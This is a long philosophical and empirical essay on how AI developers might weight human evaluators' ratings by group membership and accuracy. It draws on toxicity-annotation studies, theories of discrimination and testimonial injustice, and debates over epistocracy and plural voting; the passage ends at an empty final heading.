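So far, traits have mostly served as a reason to trust people less. A standpoint argument uses them as a reason to trust people more, on the grounds that someone's social position can give them knowledge that others lack. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that members of a group are typically well suited to judge whether a statement harms that group, partly because they are likely to have the most relevant experience. The argument has four premises:

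1. Whether a message demeans a group depends partly on facts about how people use its words and what tends to follow.
2. Members of the group are more likely than outsiders to know these facts, because they use the words or receive the messages.
3. The developer can't easily see which evaluators know these facts, but can find out who belongs to the group.
4. An evaluator who is more likely to know the relevant facts should get more weight.

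Members of a group should therefore get more weight when a message targets that group. This inference, like the Aigner-Cain formula, uses a group average in place of missing information about a person. Anyone who accepts it here can't reject trait-based weights elsewhere merely because those weights rely on group averages.

A 2019 test by Sap and colleagues supports the first premise. An automated toxicity detector gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although speakers of African American English understand the second sentence as harmless.

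Evidence for the second premise is weaker. In the Google study, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues used three pools of raters: African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and a control pool of other raters. They collected five ratings per comment from each pool on 25,500 news comments. All raters first passed a screening test, which left out ambiguous examples about the two groups to avoid imposing a "correct" answer on the points under study. The table shows the odds that each pool would apply a label, relative to the control pool.

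| Label | African American raters | LGBTQ raters |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.04 |
| Identity attack | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Insult | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Profanity | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Threat | 1.40 | 1.22 |

Most of these differences are small, but the averages may hide larger ones. Only a third of the comments were chosen for mentioning African Americans, and only a third for mentioning LGBTQ people. The disagreements also went in both directions, so comments that a pool rated more harshly than the controls offset those it rated more leniently.

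The specialised pools differed from the control pool by at least one point on the four-point toxicity scale for about 12% of comments. Of these, 71% mentioned one of the groups, compared with about 50% of the comments on which the pools' averages matched exactly. Goyal and colleagues take this as support for specialised pools. However, two thirds of the sample came from comments that mentioned a group, so 71% is only slightly above average. The study also had no second control pool to show how often two similar pools differ this much. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, two random pools of five will differ by a point or more about 11% of the time.

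Sap and colleagues' 2022 results are mixed too. Black participants were slightly more likely than white participants to find anti-Black posts offensive, but the two groups did not differ significantly on posts in African American English, where familiarity with the dialect should have helped most.

None of these studies can show that members know more, because none has correct answers to check the ratings against. A group could give higher ratings because its members recognise insults that others miss, or because they have a lower threshold for calling something an insult. Part of the question can be tested, though. The Google study defined a toxic comment as one likely to make people leave a discussion, so a developer could check whether people left. If members of the targeted group predicted this better than outsiders did, that would be direct evidence that they know more.

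A developer may also be able to do without the third premise by asking evaluators directly about their experience. Fleisig and colleagues predicted individual ratings of offensiveness on a scale from 0 to 4. Their average error was 0.87 when they knew only whether a person thought toxic posts were a problem, and 0.88 when they knew only the person's race. Neither was much better than using the text alone, which also gave 0.88.

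Using all the demographic and survey answers together reduced the error to 0.69. However, fewer than 9% of the combinations of answers belonged to more than one person, so the model may have learned to identify individuals in its training data. That could explain the contrast with the later finding that traits barely help to predict the ratings of new people.

### Better knowledge and a larger stake

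Fleisig and colleagues give a second reason for extra weight, which is that members of the targeted group are most affected. This reason is about fairness, and it could hold even if members were no more accurate than anyone else. The two reasons lead to different weights.

If members of a group get extra weight because of what they know, membership is a stand-in for that knowledge and should matter less as the developer learns about each evaluator. A member who turns out not to know the community's slang should lose the extra weight, and an outsider who has moderated its forums for ten years should gain some. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which untrained annotators were more likely than feminist and antiracist activists to mislabel posts as sexist or racist, which suggests that study and practice also matter. They also describe a classifier trained on expert labels that flagged tweets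 in Black-aligned English as sexist almost twice as often as tweets in white-aligned English, so knowing about one kind of prejudice doesn't guarantee knowing about another.

If evaluators get extra weight because they have a stake in the outcome, testing their knowledge is irrelevant. A gay teenager who has never heard a particular slur is still affected by a chatbot that uses it. The extra weight would not shrink as the developer collected gold-question scores, and a knowledgeable outsider would not qualify for it. The log-odds formula can't determine how large it should be, because the formula calculates weight only from accuracy.

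People whom a message insults have an interest in its removal, while people whose harmless posts a filter deletes have an interest in leniency. Speakers of African American English may have both interests. Fleisig and colleagues note that their approach has trouble with statements that set one group against another, such as a claim that members of one group hurt another. Both groups then have a stake, so a rule that gives more weight to the target doesn't settle whose ratings should count for more.

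In the earlier drug dose example, the patient has a large stake and the pharmacist has better knowledge. Few people would want the patient's guess about the safe maximum to outweigh the pharmacist's answer, but once the facts are settled, the patient has a stronger claim to a say in how cautious the chatbot should be. Knowledge and stake are harder to separate with slurs, since members of the group may have both. A developer can still ask evaluators how people in the community would take a message, which draws on their knowledge, and then ask whether the chatbot should be allowed to write it, which lets them weigh what is at stake.

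### Members of a group disagree too

One objection is that members of a group don't all share one view, and the data support it. In Sap and colleagues' 2022 study, Black and white participants' ratings of anti-Black posts differed by about 0.3 standard deviations. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen Black participant would give a higher average rating than a randomly chosen white participant only about 58% of the time.

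Members of a broad group can also disagree with one another. *GRASP* (2023) compares how much members of a group agree with one another and with outsiders. In one dataset, raters aged 30 to 50 had an agreement score of 0.089 among themselves and 0.104 with people of other ages. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), an analysis of the DICES conversations, found that the effects of race, gender and age on ratings depend on one another and on the content. A weight for "women" or "Asian raters" may therefore average over subgroups that react differently.

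The objection is strong against giving one group member's vote a large weight. Suppose five people rate a comment and one belongs to the group it targets. To outvote the other four, that person would need more than four times the weight of each, and the result would then depend on one individual's opinion. The objection is much weaker against consulting many members. With 20 Black and 20 white participants, the averages would fall in the expected order about 83% of the time, compared with 58% with one of each.

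Weighting also can't increase a group's influence on a comment that none of its members rated. If a group makes up 13% of the pool and five people rate each comment, about half of the comments will have no rater from that group. For a group that makes up 4.5% of the pool, 79% of comments will have none. The developer has to recruit members of the group and send them the relevant comments before weighting can help.

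Fleisig and colleagues tried to fill such gaps by predicting what members would say. One model predicted which groups a text targeted, and another predicted how members of those groups would rate it. The first model identified every target correctly for 58% of texts and at least some of the targets for 81%. Adding demographic and survey information reduced the second model's error in predicting the targeted group's average rating from 0.76 to 0.59 points. It also improved predictions of how much members would disagree with one another. This partly answers the objection, because when a text is likely to divide the targeted group, a developer can send it to human moderators instead of assigning the group a single opinion.

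They warn that such predictions can't replace actual members. Attempts to make language models impersonate annotators give further reason for caution. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) gave five small open models descriptions of the people whose ratings they were to imitate. Including one to three well-chosen traits sometimes helped, but the full description usually did worse. On politeness, adding a person's race lowered a Llama model's agreement with human ratings from 0.35 to 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement.

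### Telling an error from a value

When an evaluator keeps disagreeing with the others, the developer wants to know whether to correct the judgement or respect it. Four tests help, especially when used together.

| Cause of the disagreement | Same question later | Reasons given | After learning the facts | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Often a different answer | Missing or irrelevant | No clear pattern | Everywhere |
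| Mistaken belief | Same answer | Rest on a false claim | Answer changes | Topics that the belief affects |
| Different reading of the question | Same answer | Show another meaning | Changes once the wording is clear | Questions with the same wording |
| Different value | Same answer | Fit the answer and the facts | Answer stays | Topics that the value affects |

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers repeat items in later sessions, vary the wording and randomise the order. Wording can change people's choices even when the information is identical, as with a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate". They cite a classic study of public opinion in which people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Offering an "I don't know" option can reduce how often people invent opinions to be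 cooperative.

Repeating questions works poorly when the two answers are close in value. In the example at the start of this section, a minority evaluator with a true scale of 1 would repeat a choice about 61% of the time when the answers are one point apart, compared with 53% for a careless evaluator with a true scale of 0.47. Telling them apart with a 5% chance of error either way would take about 400 repeated pairs. If the answers are three points apart, the rates are 91% and 68%, and about 30 pairs are enough. Developers should therefore repeat the questions that people seem to feel strongly about, and leave enough time in between that evaluators don't answer from memory.

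*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* defines an annotation error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as sloppiness or a misunderstanding of the instructions, so the developer can't identify an error from the label alone. Ivey and colleagues describe earlier work in which annotators explained their labels and then assessed the explanations.

A consistent style of explanation can help to identify an evaluator, but it doesn't show that the evaluator's reasons are good. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each choice. They had recurring habits in which labels they favoured, how long their explanations were and how often they quoted the text. Written explanations may also favour people who write fluently, so a developer could offer short interviews as an alternative. In the study of three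 psychiatrists, interviews revealed the different priorities behind their ratings.

An experiment in Sap and colleagues' 2019 paper tested whether new information about dialect and race changes how people rate tweets. Separate groups of crowdworkers, about 75% of them white, rated 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweets, another also saw each tweet's likely dialect, and a third received instructions to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, raters judged that the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings in the first group, 33.1% in the second and 30.1% in the third. They found the tweet personally offensive in 26.9% of ratings in the first group and 18.0% in the third.

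Some of the original ratings thus seem to have reflected missing context rather than a settled view about offensive language. Some raters may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, which would make the information look more persuasive than it was. Most of the people who needed the information were in the majority, so a developer who gave it only to dissenters and treated the majority's first answers as correct would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Both sides should get the same facts, since any disagreement that remains is then more likely to reflect a difference in values.

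In the opening example, the careless evaluator and the minority evaluator both choose the majority's favourite 61.6% of the time overall. The careless evaluator does so at the same rate on every kind of prompt, while the minority evaluator does so 73% of the time on agreed prompts and 27% on contested ones. On 20 contested prompts, we would expect the careless evaluator to choose the majority's favourite about 12 times and the minority evaluator about 5 times. A cut-off between those counts would misclassify each kind of evaluator only about one time in 20, so comparing choices by topic needs far fewer judgments than repeating close calls.

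The developer needs to choose the topics beforehand, because searching through enough topics will turn up a pattern by chance. The developer should also check which way the groups disagree on each comment before pooling comments. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos show that if men find one comment toxic and women find another toxic, pooling the two makes both groups look internally divided and hides the difference between them. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) looks for structure without defining groups first, by separating the difficulty of each item, people's lasting tendencies, and how particular pairs of people align. In its case study, certain pairs consistently agreed or clashed, which random mistakes would not produce.

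Disagreement concentrated in certain topics doesn't prove that values are the cause. An evaluator who trained with an outdated handbook will also disagree mainly on the topics it covers, and will give the same answer every time. New information should change that evaluator's mind, so the tests need to be combined.

Prejudiced ratings can pass all four tests. A person who scores high on the scale of racist beliefs may give the same lenient ratings to anti-Black posts every week, explain them coherently, stand by them after learning the context, and judge everything else as others do. The tests would correctly classify these ratings as a difference in values, but the developer doesn't have to train a chatbot on them. Excluding them is a moral decision, and recording them as unreliable would hide that decision from anyone who later checks the data.

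## Can an accurate group judgement still wrong the evaluator?

Two evaluators, Anna and Maya, each get 8 out of 10 gold questions right. Anna belongs to an ethnic majority whose members average 80%, and Maya to a minority whose members average 74%. (These invented figures are from the earlier example of older and younger evaluators.) With so little individual data, the best estimates are 80% for Anna and 75.6% for Maya, so the developer gives Maya's votes nearly a fifth less weight. Pay is proportional to weight, so Anna earns $20 an hour and Maya about $16.

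Suppose the developer is right that minority evaluators who score 8 out of 10 average 75.6%, and that every question has a right answer, so nobody is claiming an equal say over values. Giving these evaluators less weight because of their group is still discrimination in the neutral sense Sangiuliano uses in *Discrimination*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. In that sense, to discriminate is to disadvantage somebody because of a trait, which may or may not be wrong. It is still discrimination if the motive is respectable. An employer who fires a woman because women of her age often take maternity leave discriminates by sex, even if the main aim is a fully staffed office.

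### The case for using the group average

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended group generalisations in his 2003 book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*. Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004) gives his example of insurers, whose business depends on generalising about groups. It also reports that pit bulls made up only 1% of American dogs but caused 20 of 28 recorded deaths from dog bites. On those figures, a pit bull was nearly 250 times as likely as another dog to kill someone, although almost no pit bulls did.

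Judging Maya by her test alone would still be generalising. The developer treats eight right answers as a sign of future accuracy only because test scores have predicted accuracy in other people. *What It Means to Respect Individuality* (Liu and Liang, 2020) quotes Schauer, who described individualised analysis as itself an aggregate of stereotypes.

Refusing to use relevant evidence can also hurt people. Suppose Anna and Maya are the only two people checking whether the drug doses in a chatbot's answers are safe. If they make mistakes independently, they will disagree on about 35% of answers. A developer who ignores their groups has to toss a coin in those cases and will be right 77.8% of the time overall, compared with 80% for a developer who always follows Anna. Ignoring their groups therefore adds 22 wrong verdicts per thousand answers, and patients would bear the harm.

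The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Born Free and Equal?* that wrongful discrimination is wrong mainly because of its harmful effects. As Sangiuliano explains his view, harm to people who are already badly off matters more, and small harms from many separate decisions add up. One developer's weights make little difference to Maya's group, but if every developer weighted evaluators the same way, the group would have less influence on what chatbots tell people. A critic can answer that this view makes it hard to blame any single developer.

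Counting harms gives a stronger case for giving Maya's judgements less weight than for paying her less, because the lower weight prevents some mistakes about doses, while the pay cut makes no answer more accurate. The developer may also have promised not to cut her pay this way. *The Ethics and Etiquette of Statistical Discrimination*, an economics blog post, points out that professors could predict students' abilities better by combining classroom performance with outside information. They grade on performance alone because universities have committed to judging people as individuals. If the developer advertised pay by test score, Maya can object that it broke its promise, whether or not the pay cut is also discriminatory.

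### Treating people as individuals

One common objection runs as follows:

1. A developer should treat evaluators as individuals.
2. Treating people as individuals means judging them only by their own conduct.
3. The developer lowers Maya's weight and pay because of other people's scores.
4. The developer therefore wrongs Maya.

The second premise rules out too much. A developer who ignores ethnicity and shrinks everyone's score towards the common average also judges Maya partly by other people's scores. To satisfy the premise, the developer would have to use raw scores, which are much less accurate after only ten questions.

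Eidelson, in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, rejects the premise for another reason. Sometimes "treating people as individuals" only means deciding case by case, as the football manager Harry Redknapp did when he adapted training to each player. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the effort and expense, as when a city chooses between testing every dog for aggression and banning a breed. But people who complain of discrimination usually use the phrase to mean a kind of moral respect. For Eidelson, this respect means recognising that a person is autonomous, meaning able to shape her own life, and taking account of the choices by which she has done so. It never requires anyone to ignore true and relevant facts.

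Maya's score partly reflects her choices, including what she studied and how carefully she worked. The developer therefore has to give it weight, but may limit that weight to what can be learned from ten questions. A developer who had a hundred of her answers and still paid her by the group average would fail to respect her. So would one who used a fixed weight based on traits and never looked at her record.

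Respecting Maya can even require taking her group into account. If she learned English as an adult and the gold questions are full of idioms, her eight right answers may show more skill than Anna's eight. Eidelson similarly argues that in a biased society, a person's race can affect what her achievements show about her.

Liu and Liang argue that there is a principled difference between individualised and purely statistical evidence, and that respect for individuality depends on it. If they are right, Maya could ask for more than an accurate average. The developer could meet much of that demand by giving her more gold questions.

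### Less credibility than the evidence supports

Miranda Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, describes a wrong that people suffer when others unfairly disbelieve them. Applied to Maya, the argument is:

1. It is unjust to give a speaker less credibility than the evidence supports because of prejudice against her group.
2. An evaluator's judgement is a kind of testimony, and its weight is the credibility that the developer gives it.
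3. The developer gives Maya less credibility than Anna because of Maya's group.
4. The developer therefore does Maya an injustice.

The conclusion does not follow, because the third premise compares Maya with Anna, while the first compares the credibility Maya receives with what the evidence supports. Her estimate is 75.6%, as the evidence supports. The case also lacks prejudice, which *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods (2018)* explains as a failure to respond properly to evidence. This developer would raise Maya's weight if she answered more questions correctly.

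Some philosophers think Fricker's definition is too narrow. Luzzi argues that a speaker can suffer testimonial injustice even if she gets the credibility she deserves, because two prejudices about her may cancel out. A developer could therefore reach an accurate weight for Maya unfairly, for example by assuming that members of her minority are careless and that women are unusually careful, if the two errors happened to balance.

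Perrine suggests in *Prejudice, Harming Knowers, and Testimonial Injustice* that people can be harmed as knowers without prejudice. Maya may be 80% accurate, and if so, the developer is discounting knowledge she has. That would be a loss to her, but a short test also discounts what some members of every group know, including Anna's. If this harm were enough to make the weighting unjust, ordinary testing would be unjust too.

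Fricker's objection is more useful against developers who have not shown that their judgement of a group is accurate. A developer who gives a minority less weight on a hunch, and never checks it against gold questions, may be showing the prejudice she describes.

### When more is at stake

In 2011 the philosopher Tamar Gendler reached what she called "the sad conclusion" that, where race shapes people's lives, it seems nobody can both reason well from the evidence and treat everyone fairly (quoted in *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*). In a well-known example, the historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a party at his Washington club when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Almost all the club's attendants were Black, but few of its members were.

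Defenders of moral encroachment deny that rationality requires beliefs like hers. They hold that moral considerations can affect how much evidence a belief needs. Their argument would apply to Maya like this:

1. The more harm a mistaken belief about someone could do, the more evidence it needs.
2. A mistaken belief that a minority evaluator is less reliable could add to a long history of unjust treatment.
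3. A group average and ten gold questions are not enough evidence for a belief with such high stakes.
4. The developer is therefore not justified in believing that Maya is less reliable than Anna, and wrongs her by acting on that belief.

Versions of the view differ on what is wrong with the evidence. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu imagines a "supposedly rational racist" whose evidence reflects a society shaped by racism. In her example, a waiter reads that Black diners tip less on average and correctly predicts that a particular Black diner will do so. Basu thinks the waiter still wrongs the diner. Renée Bolinger and Sarah Moss focus on the fact that the evidence is statistical, so the person being judged could be an exception.

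Gardiner replies in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* that such beliefs already fail by ordinary standards of evidence. The woman at the club overlooked that every attendant wore a uniform and that Franklin was 80. Statistics also rarely justify a flat assertion, even when nothing moral is at stake. If 95% of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one has died, we may conclude that it was probably yellow, but not that it was yellow.

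This reply fits Maya's case well. The estimates of 80% and 75.6% are only averages for people with these scores, and there is about one chance in three that Maya is more accurate than Anna. The belief that Maya is less reliable is therefore poorly supported, whatever the moral stakes. The objection is stronger against cut-offs than against graded weights, because a developer can give Maya slightly less weight without holding that belief, while one who admits only Anna to a better-paid tier acts almost as if it were certain.

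Moss would not excuse the developer so easily, because she thinks even beliefs about probabilities can wrong people. In her view, we have to keep in mind that a person may differ from others like her. The developer could do this by recording the uncertainty about Maya's true accuracy, which probably lies between 62% and 89%, and by testing her further.

Gardiner also objects that moral encroachment produces inconsistent beliefs. Most defenders ask for more evidence when a belief counts against a disadvantaged group than when it favours an advantaged one. A teacher who followed this pattern might believe that half the class will do better than average while withholding judgement about the other half. Similarly, if the two groups are equally large, everyone averages 77% and the majority averages 80%, the minority must average 74%. The developer can't consistently accept the first three claims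 and suspend judgement on the last.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a belief can wrong anyone. In *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, Basu separates this question from that of how much evidence a belief needs, and *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* argues that beliefs cannot wrong people. Maya's complaint does not depend on the answer, because the developer has also cut her pay. Mudry (2022) describes a simpler position, that the woman at the club had good evidence for her belief but should not have acted on it. Likewise, a developer could keep using the 75.6% estimate to combine votes and pay Maya the same as Anna.

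### What the lower weight expresses

Hellman (2014), in *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect*, argues that discrimination is wrong when it expresses denigration and the person or organisation doing it has power over the victim. The argument about Maya would be:

1. It is wrong to use power over people in a way that marks them as inferior.
2. The developer has power over Maya, because it sets her pay and can stop giving her work.
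3. Where people have long dismissed what members of a minority say, paying one of them less than an equal scorer because of her ethnicity marks her as inferior.
4. The developer therefore wrongs Maya, even if it meant no insult and its statistics are right.

This objection applies even if the group judgement is accurate, because it concerns what the treatment means in public. It also applies whether or not Maya feels insulted. Hellman holds that segregation also wronged the people who defied it and were not humiliated.

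Critics doubt that social meaning matters by itself. Sangiuliano gives the example of a tourist who uses a foreign word without knowing it is a slur. If the remark hurts somebody, the harm explains why it is wrong, but if nobody is hurt and the tourist is not at fault, it is hard to see what makes it wrong. One answer, which Sangiuliano attributes to Andrea Sangiovanni, is that demeaning treatment causes its own harm by denying people recognition of an identity that matters to them.

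That answer is convincing for a published pay scale with a lower rate for Maya's ethnic group. Her colleagues would know that the developer values her work less because of her ethnicity, even if a footnote cited average test scores. The answer is less convincing for a small adjustment inside a reward model, which few people would see or interpret.

### Changing the trait

The four objections give different results when the details of the case change:

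| Change to the case | Judging only by own conduct | Testimonial injustice | Moral encroachment | Demeaning treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trait is a degree | Applies | Only with prejudice | Weaker | Rarely applies |
| The trait is typing speed | Applies | Only with prejudice | Weaker | Rarely applies |
| The trait is a postcode | Applies | Only with prejudice | Depends on who lives there | Depends on who lives there |
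| The weight is hidden and pay is equal | Applies | Only with prejudice | Weaker | Doubtful |
| The minority has the higher average | Applies | Only with prejudice | Weaker | Rarely applies |
| Past injustice caused the gap | Applies | Only with prejudice | Stronger | Stronger |

The demand to judge people solely by their own conduct is the only objection that rules out all weighting by group averages, and it would also rule out shrinking scores toward a common average. Fricker's objection concerns how the developer arrived at the weight. Under moral encroachment and Hellman's objection, whether the weighting is wrong depends on which trait is used and for what purpose.

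A degree is partly the result of a person's choices, so Eidelson's account gives the developer a reason to count it. But it may also reflect who could afford to study. Philosophers use the term indirect discrimination for rules that don't mention a group but disadvantage its members more than others. In Sangiuliano's example, an employer fires everyone under 5 feet 10 inches, so far more women than men lose their jobs. Extra pay for fast typing could similarly disadvantage people with disabilities, and extra weight for degrees could disadvantage Maya's minority.

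Weighting evaluators by postcode can come closer to direct discrimination. If everyone in Maya's minority lived in one postcode and nobody else did, a lower weight for that postcode would affect exactly the same people as a lower weight for the minority. Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen classify such a perfect proxy as neither direct nor indirect discrimination. Maya would lose the same amount of money however it was classified.

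### Hidden weights and favoured groups

Suppose the developer pays both women $20 and lowers Maya's weight only inside the reward model, where she will never notice. Philosophers have discussed a similar case in which a sexist employer fires a woman who soon finds a better job and never learns the real reason she was fired. Many people think he wronged her even though she ended up better off. The usual explanation is that he discounted her interests because she was a woman. Maya's developer has no such motive, so by this explanation she has no complaint about an accurate hidden weight. But she can't point out mistakes in a weight she doesn't know about, which matters a great deal if the weight is in fact inaccurate.

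Now suppose the minority has the higher average, perhaps because the questions are about its dialect, and Anna gets the lower weight. Anna could object as strongly as Maya did that the developer is judging her by other people's scores. She would find it harder to say that the weight demeans her, because her group has no history of being disbelieved. Defenders of moral encroachment would usually also think that less is at stake.

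Favouring one group always reduces the other's influence. When two evaluators disagree, only the difference between their weights matters, so a bonus for Anna has the same effect as a penalty of the same size for Maya. The objections therefore still apply if a developer describes the lower weight as normal and the higher one as a reward.

### When past injustice caused the gap

Suppose the six-point gap exists because a government underfunded the minority's schools for decades. The averages would still be correct. Basu thinks that people who rely on facts produced by racism should take more care and look for further evidence. According to Sangiuliano, Hellman argues that using a criterion that reflects past discrimination can compound the injustice, because the person using it becomes implicated in the original wrong and amplifies it.

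Gardiner answers that no true fact is racist, and that people need to know such facts to recognise injustice. A developer who deleted the ethnicity column would never learn that the schools had left a gap. For Gardiner, much depends on whether someone takes the 74% figure as evidence of bad schooling or as evidence that the minority is naturally less capable. A developer who draws the second conclusion is wrong about the cause and will make bad predictions as a result. For example, if Maya went to a well-funded school abroad, the average for people who attended the underfunded schools does not apply to her.

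The history gives the developer little reason to ignore the gap when combining votes about drug doses. A wrong dose is just as dangerous when the government is to blame for the evaluator's mistake, and some of the patients will belong to the minority themselves. The pay cut is harder to defend, because Maya loses income over her government's neglect and no patient is protected. Paying her the same as Anna would cost the developer about $4 more an hour and would not change any verdict.

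## Competence and the claim to an equal say

All the questions Anna and Maya judged had right answers. Suppose the developer now asks them whether a chatbot should give its own opinion on abortion, and still gives Maya's vote less weight because her group does worse on questions about drug doses. She can reply that knowledge of doses is irrelevant here, that millions of people will use the system, and that nobody has shown that Anna's values deserve a larger share in shaping it. Political philosophers have long debated a similar complaint from citizens who would get fewer votes because they know less.

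### The case for unequal votes

John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), argued that nearly everyone should have a vote but that some people should have several. When two people who share an interest in a decision disagree, one has to give way, and Mill thought it more unjust for the person with better judgement to do so. He applied this only to shared concerns, since in private matters people may follow their own opinion, however unwise.

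Mill would have preferred to test people's education directly, but Britain had no trustworthy general examination. He therefore relied on indirect evidence and proposed extra votes for graduates, members of the professions and people who had held a demanding job for perhaps three years. He rejected wealth as a criterion, except as a stopgap, because success depends so much on luck. He also insisted that the educated never have enough extra votes to outweigh everyone else, and that anyone, however poor, be able to earn the same votes by passing a voluntary examination. Many interpreters think Mill wanted plural voting only during the transition to universal suffrage, but *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) argues that he meant it to last.

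Philosophers call a system that gives knowledgeable citizens more power an epistocracy. Its best-known defender is the Georgetown professor Jason Brennan, who summarised his book *Against Democracy* in the Los Angeles Times (2016). He blames voters' ignorance on their incentives. Many people would learn economics if passing a course earned them $10 million, but few would bother for a 1 in 100 million chance of it, and a single vote is about as unlikely to matter.

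Brennan's moral argument begins with juries. Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, says that a defendant shouldn't have to accept a verdict from jurors who ignored the evidence or hated the defendant's religion, even if the verdict happens to be correct. Governments also impose serious decisions by force, so he thinks citizens have a right to competent voters. He has described several kinds of epistocracy, and each has a rough equivalent in AI feedback:

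| Voting system | Closest equivalent for evaluators |
|---|---|
| Everyone votes, but people who pass a knowledge test get extra votes | Higher reliability weights for high scorers |
| Only people who pass the test vote | A screening test that excludes low scorers |
| A lottery picks 10,000 citizens, who vote after an exercise that builds their competence | A random panel that trains before it judges |
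| A "simulated oracle" estimates what the public would want if it knew more | Adjusting a panel's votes for what its members don't know |

### Why knowing more may not be enough

The philosopher David Estlund has given two replies. The first concerns authority. As Brennan reports it, Estlund thinks the case for epistocracy rests on three claims:

1. Some political questions have correct answers.
2. Some citizens know more of those answers than others.
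3. Their greater knowledge justifies giving them authority over people who know less.

Estlund accepts the first two and rejects the third. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asked in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006). If being right were enough, Catholics would be entitled to rule everyone else if Catholicism were true. He holds that expertise justifies political power only if a wide range of reasonable people, including those who are mistaken, could accept the claim to expertise. He suspects that no group's claim to superior political wisdom would meet this condition.

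Brennan answers that he needs only the negative claim that incompetence disqualifies people from holding power over others. He concedes that a voting exam would still fail Estlund's test, because reasonable people disagree about where competence begins. But he considers the exam less unjust than letting incompetent people vote.

This answer supports a developer's decision to remove an evaluator who clicks at random, but it gives much less support to counting a lawyer's vote three times and a careful teacher's once. The lawyer and the teacher are both competent, so the lawyer's extra votes would again depend on the claim that knowing more justifies having more power. The developer doesn't need that claim for questions of fact, because there it is only deciding whom to believe.

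Expertise may also fail to give authority if people can't recognize experts. According to *Authority and Expertise*, an expert's authority has to compensate for other people's unreliability, so it isn't justified if obeying the expert raises much the same problems for them as judging for themselves. People who can't tell a good policy from a bad one may also be unable to tell an expert from an impostor. Kogelmann (2022), in *Finding the Epistocrats*, argues that epistocrats have no way to identify competent voters.

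### Hidden biases among the educated

Estlund's second reply, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), is the demographic objection. He grants that a well-educated population would govern itself more wisely than a poorly educated one, other things being equal. But a mixed population wouldn't necessarily do better by giving its educated members extra votes, because the people who get an education may differ from the rest in other ways. If they were more racist, for example, their racism could cancel the benefit of their education.

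A defender of extra votes for the educated can try to correct for demographic bias by giving them only to a subset that matches the population in race, class and gender. If a critic raises religion or sexual orientation, the defender can match those too. But nobody can reliably test for concealed racism, and the educated might share a damaging trait that no one has thought of. Estlund imagines, without claiming it is likely, that they might be more sexually frustrated and therefore govern puritanically. He requires an arrangement that every reasonable person could accept, so a reasonable suspicion of such a trait is enough to rule out the extra votes.

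Few ways of distributing power could meet that standard. But Estlund applies it evenly, since he also rejects the argument that victims of injustice should get extra votes because they understand justice better. By the same reasoning, members of a group that a message targets could not claim extra weight for their insight, though they might still claim it for their stake in the outcome.

In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* (2021), Ingham and Wiens generalise the objection so that it does not need Estlund's standard. They compare political knowledge to statins, which lower the risk of heart disease. People who take statins can still have more heart disease than people who don't, because those at high risk are the ones who take them. Similarly, knowledge could improve anyone's political judgement, yet the people who have it could still judge worse than the people who lack it.

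Suppose evaluators compare answers about tax policy, and one answer in each pair really is better. People who know no economics and have no strong party loyalty choose it 60% of the time. Knowing economics adds 10 percentage points to that rate, and strong party loyalty subtracts 20. Loyalists read more about politics, so they make up 80% of the people who pass an economics test and 20% of those who fail. Those who pass therefore choose the better answer 54% of the time, and those who fail choose it 56% of the time.

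The hidden trait needn't be a vice. In one of Ingham and Wiens's examples, a minority has good historical reasons to distrust a party that happens to be the worse choice in this election. Members of the minority have had fewer chances to attend university, so a test of economics excludes many of them, even though their distrust would have led them to vote correctly.

The objection is weaker when the task is building a bridge. Engineering knowledge may correlate with being male or middle class, but these traits probably don't affect which design an engineer thinks will stand up, and the organisers can exclude anyone with a financial interest. Developers can also answer the objection with gold questions. If pharmacists do better than laypeople on gold questions about doses, their scores already include the effect of any hidden bias on that kind of question. The danger is in using those scores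 to weight votes on contested questions, where developers have no answer key to check whether the bias outweighs the knowledge.

### The defenders' answers

In *The Demographic Objection to Democracy*, Brennan (2020) first answers that democracies have the same problem, since richer people and ethnic majorities vote at higher rates, even where voting is compulsory. He ranks eight systems by how much extra influence they give to advantaged groups. The simulated oracle and the lottery give the least, ordinary democracy is in the middle, and plural voting and restricted suffrage give the most. An objection based on unequal representation therefore counts against Mill's plural voting more than against epistocracy in general. It also counts against an equally weighted pool of evaluators if some groups are much more likely to sign up.

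According to Ingham and Wiens, he also argues that people don't generally vote out of self-interest, so an unrepresentative electorate would not simply favour itself. But party loyalists in the tax example may sincerely want what is best for the country and still be wrong.

The lottery is a better answer, depending on its details. Claudio López-Guerra, who proposed it, would let everyone who completed the training vote. If everyone chosen takes part and the training works, the voters differ from the public only in knowing more. In Brennan's version, they must also pass a test. Ingham and Wiens point out that this brings back the selection problem, because partisans may be more eager to pass. A developer who trains a random panel should therefore be wary of removing members who later do badly on a quiz.

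None of this proves that equal votes produce better decisions. Less informed voters have biases too, and Ingham and Wiens say their objection is not an argument for universal suffrage. The main defense of equal votes on contested questions therefore has to be fairness.

### What would people choose if they knew more?

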